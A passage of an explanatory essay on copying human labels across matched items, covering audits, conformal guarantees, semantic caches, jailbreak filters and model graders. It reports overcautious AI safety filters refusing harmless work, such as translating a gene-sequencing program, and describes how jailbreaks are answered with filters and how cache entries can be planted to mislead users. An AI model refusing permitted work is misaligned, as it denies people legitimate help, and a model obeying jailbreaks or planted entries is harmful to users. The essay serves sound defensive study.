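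That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on whether the sample happened to include one popular item. The auditor can reduce the uncertainty by checking all the most popular originals and sampling the rest. Suppose a bank has 9,900 entries with 50 copies each and 100 entries with 50,000 copies each. The popular entries are 1% of the bank but account for 91% of the copies.

If the auditor draws 300 entries from the whole bank and finds no errors, up to 99 entries could still be wrong. If those 99 were all popular, 90% of the copied verdicts would be wrong. If the auditor instead uses the 300 checks on all 100 popular entries and 200 of the others, and again finds no errors, at most about 1.5% of the less popular entries are wrong. Because the less popular entries have so few copies, at most 0.13% of the copied verdicts are then wrong.

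An auditor can also draw matches at random and check the original behind each one. Originals with more matches come up more often, so the auditor does not have to weight them.

These designs find mistaken originals, but to find false matches and misapplied verdicts, the auditor also has to check the matching posts. It is usually better to spread those checks across many originals than to check many posts from a few. When Broska and Howes had human labels for only 5% of their frames, concentrating those labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading them across all broadcasts.

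### Probably approximately correct labels

An audit measures errors after the software makes its decisions. Statisticians have also developed ways to limit errors in advance when an AI model extends human labels to new items. These methods don't require a new item to match an old one, because the model labels each item itself.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, combine cheap AI labels with expensive human ones. The user chooses a maximum error rate, ε, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, α. If both are 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the finished labels are wrong. For a set of 10,000 posts, the method works like this:

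1. The AI model labels every post and gives each label an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.
2. People label a random sample of the posts, which shows where the model was wrong.
3. For each possible cutoff, the software uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the errors that would remain if the company kept every AI label with a score up to that cutoff. It expresses the bound as a share of all 10,000 posts.
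4. The software picks the lowest cutoff at which the bound exceeds ε.
5. People label every post with a score at or above the cutoff. The AI labels stand for the rest.

For example, if the bounds are 1.8% at a score of 0.1, 3.9% at 0.2 and 5.6% at 0.3, people label the posts that score 0.3 or more.

The method can safely try thousands of cutoffs, which would normally make at least one wrong bound likely, because raising the cutoff can only add errors. It can fail only if its bound is too low at the lowest cutoff where the true error rate exceeds ε, and the chance of that is at most α.

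The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the uncertainty scores; good scores only reduce labeling costs. If the model is often wrong about posts with low uncertainty scores, those errors will show up in the sample, the cutoff will fall, and people will have to label more posts.

Candès and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, with ε and α both set to 5%. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and ResNet-152, an older image classifier, labelled the pictures.

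| Task | Error rate with AI labels only | Human labels saved | Error rate that 95% of runs stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

Simply picking an uncertainty cutoff gave erratic results. When people labelled every headline for which GPT-4o's uncertainty was 10% or more, 10.1% of the final labels on global warming were wrong, twice the limit. A stricter cutoff of 5% kept the error rate on misinformation to 0.1% but reduced human labelling by only 2.7%.

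On the political bias task, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the human labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Software trained to send each article to the more suitable of the two raised the saving to 42%. These models are now old, so the savings are probably a poor guide to what current ones would achieve.

### Which labels the 5% refers to

The limit applies to the whole set, including the labels that people supplied, which the method counts as correct. The error rate among the AI's own labels can therefore be much higher than the limit. With a fixed cutoff of 10%, GPT-4o labelled 17.8% of the articles on political bias, and 2.95% of the whole set ended up wrong. That is below 5%, but all the errors were among the AI's labels, so about one in six of those was wrong. This higher rate is the relevant one for somebody whose post the AI has labelled.

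*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) addresses this with Conformal Labeling, which limits the share of wrong labels among those it accepts from the AI. That share is closer to what a moderation team needs to know before acting on a label without human review.

A newer method, *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adds a middle step. It uses two cutoffs to send the easiest items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and the rest to people. On a set of mathematics problems, this cost 78.5% less than using only human labels and kept errors below 5%. The saving might be smaller in moderation, where even trained reviewers disagree about the right answer.

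HyPAC's guarantee also covers future items if they come from the same distribution as the sample. The 2025 method doesn't require this assumption, but its guarantee covers only the items the user started with, so a company that uses it to label a set of posts gets no guarantee about later ones.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a setting, such as a match threshold, so that the expected loss on the next item stays below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, take a labelled sample of n items and choose the least cautious setting for which

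[n / (n + 1)] × (average loss in the sample) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the limit on the expected loss, and B is the largest loss that one item can cause. Suppose a company wants to miss no more than 5% of altered copies and tests its software on 999 of them. Each miss counts as a loss of 1, so the rule becomes (misses + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.05. The company can use the tightest threshold that misses no more than 49 of the 999.

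This guarantee is weaker than the previous one because it holds only on average over many possible samples. In one experiment, researchers set a 10% limit on the share of each gut polyp that software could miss in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

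The original method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Missed copies meet this requirement, since loosening the threshold can only find more of them. The share of matches that are wrong does not, because tightening the threshold might remove proportionally more right matches than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases if the procedure for choosing the setting is stable, which roughly means that one extra item would not change the result much.

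Another successor, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), makes the rule less cautious where the original leaves some of the permitted error unused. It still assumes that the next item is exchangeable with the sample, meaning that all orderings of the items are equally likely.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures an error rate but does not limit it. An AI model judges every item, people judge a random sample, and the difference between them in the sample corrects the model's total. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimate of an average as

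(average AI judgment on the unlabelled items) + (average of human minus AI judgments in the sample)

Suppose a model reviews a million copied verdicts and flags 3% of them as wrong. People check 1,000 others, drawn at random from the same collection, and find 20 errors, while the model flags 28 of the same 1,000. The model therefore overstated the error rate by 0.8 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting that from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 2.2%.

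If the model and the people disagreed about only 12 of the 1,000 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. With the human checks alone, it would be about 0.9. A more accurate model would reduce the margin further, while a poor one could increase it. An extension called PPI++ avoids this problem, at least in large samples, by giving less weight to a poor model's predictions. With or without this extension, the interval is valid even if the model is biased.

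Relying on the model alone is much riskier. The face recognition system in the study of Japanese news missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances. Confidence intervals based only on its output contained the true figure about 20% of the time, even after the researchers allowed for the correlation between frames.

Two papers from November 2026 adapt these ideas to continuous testing. Companies that audit every day may stop as soon as the result looks good, and stopping this way makes an ordinary confidence interval misleading. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops, and uses the AI's judgments to choose which items people check.

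*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows that using an imperfect AI judge increases the number of sessions needed. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether sessions in a dataset had failed, and checked some of its answers against the truth. At a tolerance of 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions with perfect labels, 6,291 with a method based on probably approximately correct labels, and 8,943 with prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference used about 70% fewer true labels than the probably approximately correct method, so it is attractive when sessions are easy to collect and human time is scarce.

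### When the sample is not representative

These guarantees depend on how the auditor chose the sample. The auditor can oversample some kinds of items if they know the probability of choosing each one and correct for it. With appeals, nobody knows the probability that a given decision will be appealed, and it may depend on whether the decision was wrong. Song and colleagues tested a similar problem on housing data, where the chance of having a label depended on the missing value itself. Every method gave biased estimates, including the ordinary one using only real labels. A company therefore cannot correct the bias in a sample of appeals by adding AI predictions.

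The sample also has to resemble the items the company will act on later. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of measuring a clothing classifier's error rate on pictures rotated by 20 degrees. No number of labels on unrotated pictures could establish that rate to the desired accuracy, but labelling some pictures of both kinds could. Similarly, once the mix of uploads changes, the company needs labels from the new mix to establish a match threshold's error rate.

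Statisticians can correct for some changes. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers cases where the mix of items differs between the labelled and unlabelled data, and mentions problematic online comments as one use. Such a correction helps if, for example, screenshots become more common but the software is as accurate on them as before. It would not be enough if people started making pictures to deceive the software.

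### When the human labels are wrong

Most of these methods assume the human label is correct. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 checks shows that the true rate is below about 1.2%, not 1%. If they notice half, the bound is 2%. If they share the original reviewers' misunderstanding of a rule, they may notice none of the resulting errors, so the audit can't bound the rate of those errors.

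AI models can learn the same misunderstanding. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a widely used collection of 400,000 labelled documents whose categories never had clear boundaries. As a result, many labels were wrong in the same way. Models trained on those labels repeated the errors with high confidence, so software that looks for disagreements between model and label could not reliably find them. The paper concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

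Confident errors also weaken the common practice of having people review only the items on which a model is unsure. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. For those trained on labels from language models, the share was 11% to 39%, depending on the classifier and the language model. Reviewers who saw only the uncertain posts would miss all of these errors, while a random sample from every confidence level would include some of them.

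### What an average hides

A guarantee about the average error rate does not protect any particular person from a wrong label. If a company's limit is 5% and 3% of its labels are wrong, it has met its target, but the people affected by those wrong labels are no better off.

The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 2% of posts are Spanish-language political cartoons and the system gets all of them wrong, while it gets only 1% of other posts wrong. The overall error rate is just under 3%, so a 5% limit would allow the company to remove every such cartoon.

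Some newer methods give guarantees for separate groups. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) labels biological cells as they arrive in a stream, sending randomly chosen cells to an expert and controlling the long-run error rate among the rest. It also considers the error rate for each true cell type, because some types are rare but medically important. Angelopoulos applies conformal risk control to predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies which guarantees are possible for groups and what their limits are.

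Bounding the error rate for each group requires more human labels than bounding the overall rate. To show with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 independent checks without an error. Twenty groups require about 6,000 checks, or about 12,000 if the 95% confidence must apply to all 20 bounds at once. For a small language community, the bank may not contain 300 original verdicts to check.

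## Copying human labels in AI training and oversight

AI developers also extend a few human judgments to many items, mostly documents, questions and chatbot conversations. The software usually matches these items by meaning instead of appearance, using embeddings like SSCD's but computed from text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.

| Practice | Original verdict | What counts as similar | Most likely error | How a mistake comes to light |
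|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | A person flags a document as harmful | A close fingerprint or embedding | Misapplied verdict | Somebody reads a sample of the removed documents |
| Grading AI outputs | Experts judge some examples | A model's reading of the examples | Misapplied verdict | Experts grade new outputs and compare |
| Filtering misuse | A person confirms that a reported prompt is an attack | A high score from a filter trained on variations of it | False match | Users complain, or the filter refuses harmless test prompts |
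| Reusing stored answers | A person or model accepts an answer to one question | A close embedding of the new question | False match | Somebody compares stored answers with fresh ones |
| Sampling usage logs | A person reads a few conversations from a group | Close embeddings within the group | Misapplied verdict | Somebody reads more of the group |

The column of likely errors is a judgment based on how each practice works, not a measurement. Mistaken originals can occur in all five.

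### Why meaning is harder to threshold than appearance

Lightly edited copies of a picture are usually much closer to the original than unrelated pictures are, so a match threshold can be set in the gap between them. Questions have no such gap, because two questions with no words in common can mean the same thing, and two nearly identical ones can need opposite answers.

A crude embedding can place a sentence closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase. Suppose each word is a unit vector at right angles to all the others, and a sentence's embedding is the sum of its words. Deleting "not" from a sentence of 12 different words leaves 11 in common, so the cosine similarity is 11 / √(12 × 11), or 0.96. A 12-word paraphrase that shares four words with the original has a similarity of 4 / 12, or 0.33. Any similarity threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the sentence with the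 opposite meaning.

Real embedding models handle paraphrases much better, because they give related words similar directions and take word order into account. But "safe" and "dangerous" appear in the same kinds of sentences, so a model that learns from those sentences tends to give them similar directions too.

A change of purpose can be impossible to detect from the wording alone. "How much paracetamol would harm a toddler?" could come from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets or from somebody planning a poisoning. The two messages have a similarity of exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them, although the rest of the conversation might.

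### Stored answers for similar questions

A semantic cache stores a chatbot's answers and reuses them when someone asks a similar question, which saves the cost of running the model again. The original verdict is the judgment that an answer suits the first question. A model often makes that judgment, but a company can also have staff approve answers to common questions.

*A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method. The software computes an embedding of the new question and reuses an answer if the similarity to any stored question exceeds a threshold. As with a bank of pictures, storing more questions creates more chances of a false match. The paper warns that even the best models measure similarity of meaning inaccurately, and recommends stricter thresholds for some types of content than for ordinary text.

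Stricter thresholds also miss more valid matches, though. In tests on pairs of similar questions from the website Quora, *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about 10% of reused answers were wrong at a similarity threshold of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.97 and a second model to recheck the matches, only 3% were wrong, but the cache found matches for only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered.

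Suppose 100,000 incoming questions have a suitable stored answer. At the strict setting, the cache answers about 20,000 of them correctly, gives about 600 wrong answers and leaves the other 80,000 questions to the model. The company gives up most of the savings, and the error rate is still too high according to *TweakLLM*, which reports that real services usually require at least 99% precision. Real conversations are more varied than Quora questions, so the cache would probably find an even smaller share of the reusable answers.

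*TweakLLM* uses a small model to adapt the stored answer to the new question. This could fix an answer that names the wrong city, but if the stored answer was wrong for its original question, the model may just reword the mistake.

A company can also choose an error budget, the share of wrong answers it will accept. According to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), a system called vCache introduced this to semantic caches. It learns separately for each stored answer when reuse is safe. But an entry can't serve anyone until it has collected four labels of its own, so the cache keeps sending the model questions that the cache could have answered. Caches with a fixed threshold can instead exceed the budget, because nothing keeps their errors within it.

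The November paper proposes setting one threshold from labels pooled across entries. These labels are easy to collect, because whenever the cache sends a question to the model, the software can check whether a stored answer would have been good enough. The system also keeps tracking its errors instead of relying on a threshold set once, which is sensible because the mix of questions changes.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) addresses stored entries planted to mislead users. It adds another check on each close match and has the model generate a new answer if the match fails that check.

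Wrongly reused answers are hard for users to notice. Somebody who asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy and gets a fluent answer about breastfeeding may not realise that it was written for another question. The company can find such errors by sending a random 1% of matched questions to the model anyway and having people check the cases where the new answer disagrees with the reused one. This would not reveal a mistake that the model makes both times.

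### Filters trained on a few reported attacks

Companies that run chatbots also face jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful material it would normally refuse to write. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing only one or a few examples.

A language model first wrote about 1,000 variations for each type of attack, imitating the style of the reported examples but asking for other harmful things. The researchers then used these variations and harmless prompts to build five kinds of defence. The most successful was a filter, a small language model trained to recognise attacks before they reached the chatbot. With just one example of each type, this filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions by 93.6%.

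Two other defences copied verdicts more literally. One searched for text patterns, and the other classified prompts by their embeddings. Both lost more of their effectiveness on altered attacks than the trained filter did.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and the trained filter caused only a small one. But if a service receives 50 million harmless prompts a day, even an increase of 0.1 percentage points means 50,000 more wrong refusals daily.

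The test may also have been too easy. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Software had already removed inappropriate content from them, which probably excluded some of the prompts most likely to cause false matches, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The defences also used WildChat prompts as their examples of harmless content, and the researchers acknowledge that this may partly explain the trained filter's good result. A company should therefore also test its filter on harmless questions about medicine, chemistry and computer security.

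The experiment started from attacks that had worked, so it did not test what happens when a reviewer reports a harmless prompt by mistake. The language model would then write 1,000 harmful requests in the style of the harmless one, and the filter might learn to treat that style as a sign of misuse. The risk would be lower if the training examples also included many harmless prompts in that style.

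Users have recently complained about wrong refusals. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to help translate a program for analysing gene-sequencing data into another programming language. A safety filter immediately rejected the request and offered to pass it to an older model. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, written in November, Turner (2026) was impressed by a newer version but warned that anyone doing real biology with it would probably run into a safety filter.

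Two people's experiences are little evidence of how often such refusals happen, and it is unclear whether Anthropic trained the filter on variations of reported attacks. But a request to rewrite a sequencing program shares a lot of vocabulary with a dangerous request about genetics, which is how a false match would arise.

### Removing training data and sampling usage logs

Users whose requests are refused can complain. But when a developer removes documents from a model's training data because they resemble flagged ones, usually nobody receives a notice or appeals. The writers may not even know that their work was in the collection.

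Removing duplicates carries a similar risk, since unrelated pictures in the MONET collection had nearly identical hashes. Matching by meaning also applies verdicts to content they don't fit. If a reviewer flags a page of instructions for poisoning someone, the most similar pages may include first-aid advice, toxicology lectures and news reports about a poisoning trial.

A low overall error rate can hide heavy losses in one subject. Suppose a developer removes 10 million of 1 billion documents, and 2% of the removals, or 200,000, are wrong. Those errors are only 0.02% of the collection, but if they are all first-aid pages about poisoning, and the collection had only 250,000 such pages, the model will learn from just a fifth of them. The developer can catch this by keeping the removed documents for a while, grouping them by subject and having people read a random sample from each group. Testing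 the finished model on first aid might also reveal the gap, but only after the developer has paid for the training.

A large service logs far too many conversations for its staff to read, and many are private. Software can group them by subject, and a person can then read a few from each group and decide what the group is about. In effect, the software copies that verdict to the rest of the group, which nobody has read.

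Suppose a group contains 5,000 conversations about household chemicals, and 50 of them (1%) are from people who want to hurt somebody. A reviewer who reads 20 at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of the 50 (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading the conversations furthest from the centre of the group would not necessarily help, because distance from the centre reflects unusual wording rather than unusual purpose.

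Sampling therefore works well for learning what most people use a chatbot for, but it does not reliably show that a group contains no misuse. A reviewer's summary should describe only the group, and the company should not use it to clear or penalise individual users.

### Model graders and expert judgment

Developers use language models to grade other models' work because experts are too slow and expensive to grade all of it. The grader uses a set of criteria, called a rubric, or examples that experts have judged.

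Language models can grade well when the rubric is specific. *Idea2Plan* (2025) had models grade research plans by answering yes/no questions drawn from a published paper on the same idea, and found that their grades agreed well with those of human experts. But the questions already contain most of the judgment, so one badly chosen question would affect the grade of every plan for that idea.

Models do much worse when the experts' judgment is hard to write down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other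 on a five-point scale.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Almost all of the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

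Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences did not reliably help. The table gives the share of pairs each model judged correctly:

| Model | Rubric only | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 54% |

With so few pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The models' explanations, which are more informative, often relied on shortcuts, such as favouring proposals that used techniques a particular researcher liked. A grader that does this copies the verdict on one proposal to another that merely resembles it.

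The models also had a consistent bias. The rubric told graders not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss, but the models did. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A bias like this is worse than random error because the grader will keep favouring the same kind of proposal however many outputs it grades.

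Some of the difficulty comes from the human labels. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly confident judgments were counted. Requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

The test also copies human judgments. A single researcher's scores decide each label, and a proposal can appear in up to 10 pairs, so one misreading could make 10 labels wrong. Baig and colleagues set this limit because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

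A comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, especially since Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to reason less. Both the models and the researchers might do better with more time and tools.

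Despite this result, models can do well at research when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best of the human experts, reaching the same scores with less than half the computation. In that test, a failed experiment shows the model that it was wrong. A grader that extends expert preferences gets no such correction, so the developer has to provide it by having experts regularly grade a random sample of the outputs the grader scores.

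### One wrong label and 2,000 copies

An invented case shows how the safeguards from earlier sections would work here. A nurse asks a chatbot how much paracetamol would harm a toddler, and explains later in the conversation that a child has just swallowed some tablets. A reviewer misses the explanation and labels the transcript "planning to poison someone". Software copies the label to 2,000 other transcripts with similar embeddings, each from a different user. Of these, 1,960 are from worried parents, nurses and students, and 40 are from people who want to poison someone.

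The first safeguard is to record where each copied label came from, including the original transcript's ID, the similarity score and the version of the embedding model. This record doesn't reveal the mistake, but without it the company appears to have 2,001 separate judgments that all agree, and anyone who finds one wrong label has no way to find the rest.

An audit could find the mistake, depending on how the auditor chooses what to check. Suppose the company has 10,000 original labels and 500,000 copies.

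| What the auditor checks | Chance of including the nurse's transcript |
|---|---|
| 300 original labels, chosen at random | 3% |
| The originals behind 300 copied labels, chosen at random | 70% |
| Every original with at least 1,000 copies | 100% |

The last method is practical because at most 500 originals can have that many copies. The auditor still has to notice the error, so they should read the whole transcript and judge it before seeing the existing label. A company that looked only at its overall error rate might never investigate, because the 1,960 wrong copies are less than 0.4% of the total.

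Human review matters most if the company plans to suspend the users. Without it, 1,960 innocent people lose their accounts. If reviewers read each user's own transcript and catch 80% of the wrong labels, about 390 innocent people still lose their accounts. The company can reduce this much further by pausing all copies of a label once reviewers have rejected five of them, just as Meta's circuit breaker responds to successful appeals. On average, reviewers would reach five rejections after six or seven reviews, and only about one innocent user would have lost an account by then.

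But if the company uses the labels only to train a filter or count types of misuse, no review takes place and no user has a reason to complain, so the audit is the only one of these safeguards likely to find the mistake.

Once somebody finds the error, the company should withdraw all 2,000 copied labels but not replace them with "harmless", because that would clear the 40 people who meant harm. It should send the transcripts back for review, starting with those of suspended users, and restore the accounts of users found innocent.

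Deleting the labels does not change a filter that has already learned from them. The company has to retrain the filter without the 2,000 transcripts and any model-written variations of them, then test it on questions from parents and nurses about accidental poisoning. The company also has to correct any misuse statistics it has published, since they may wrongly count about 1,960 of the transcripts as poisoning plots.
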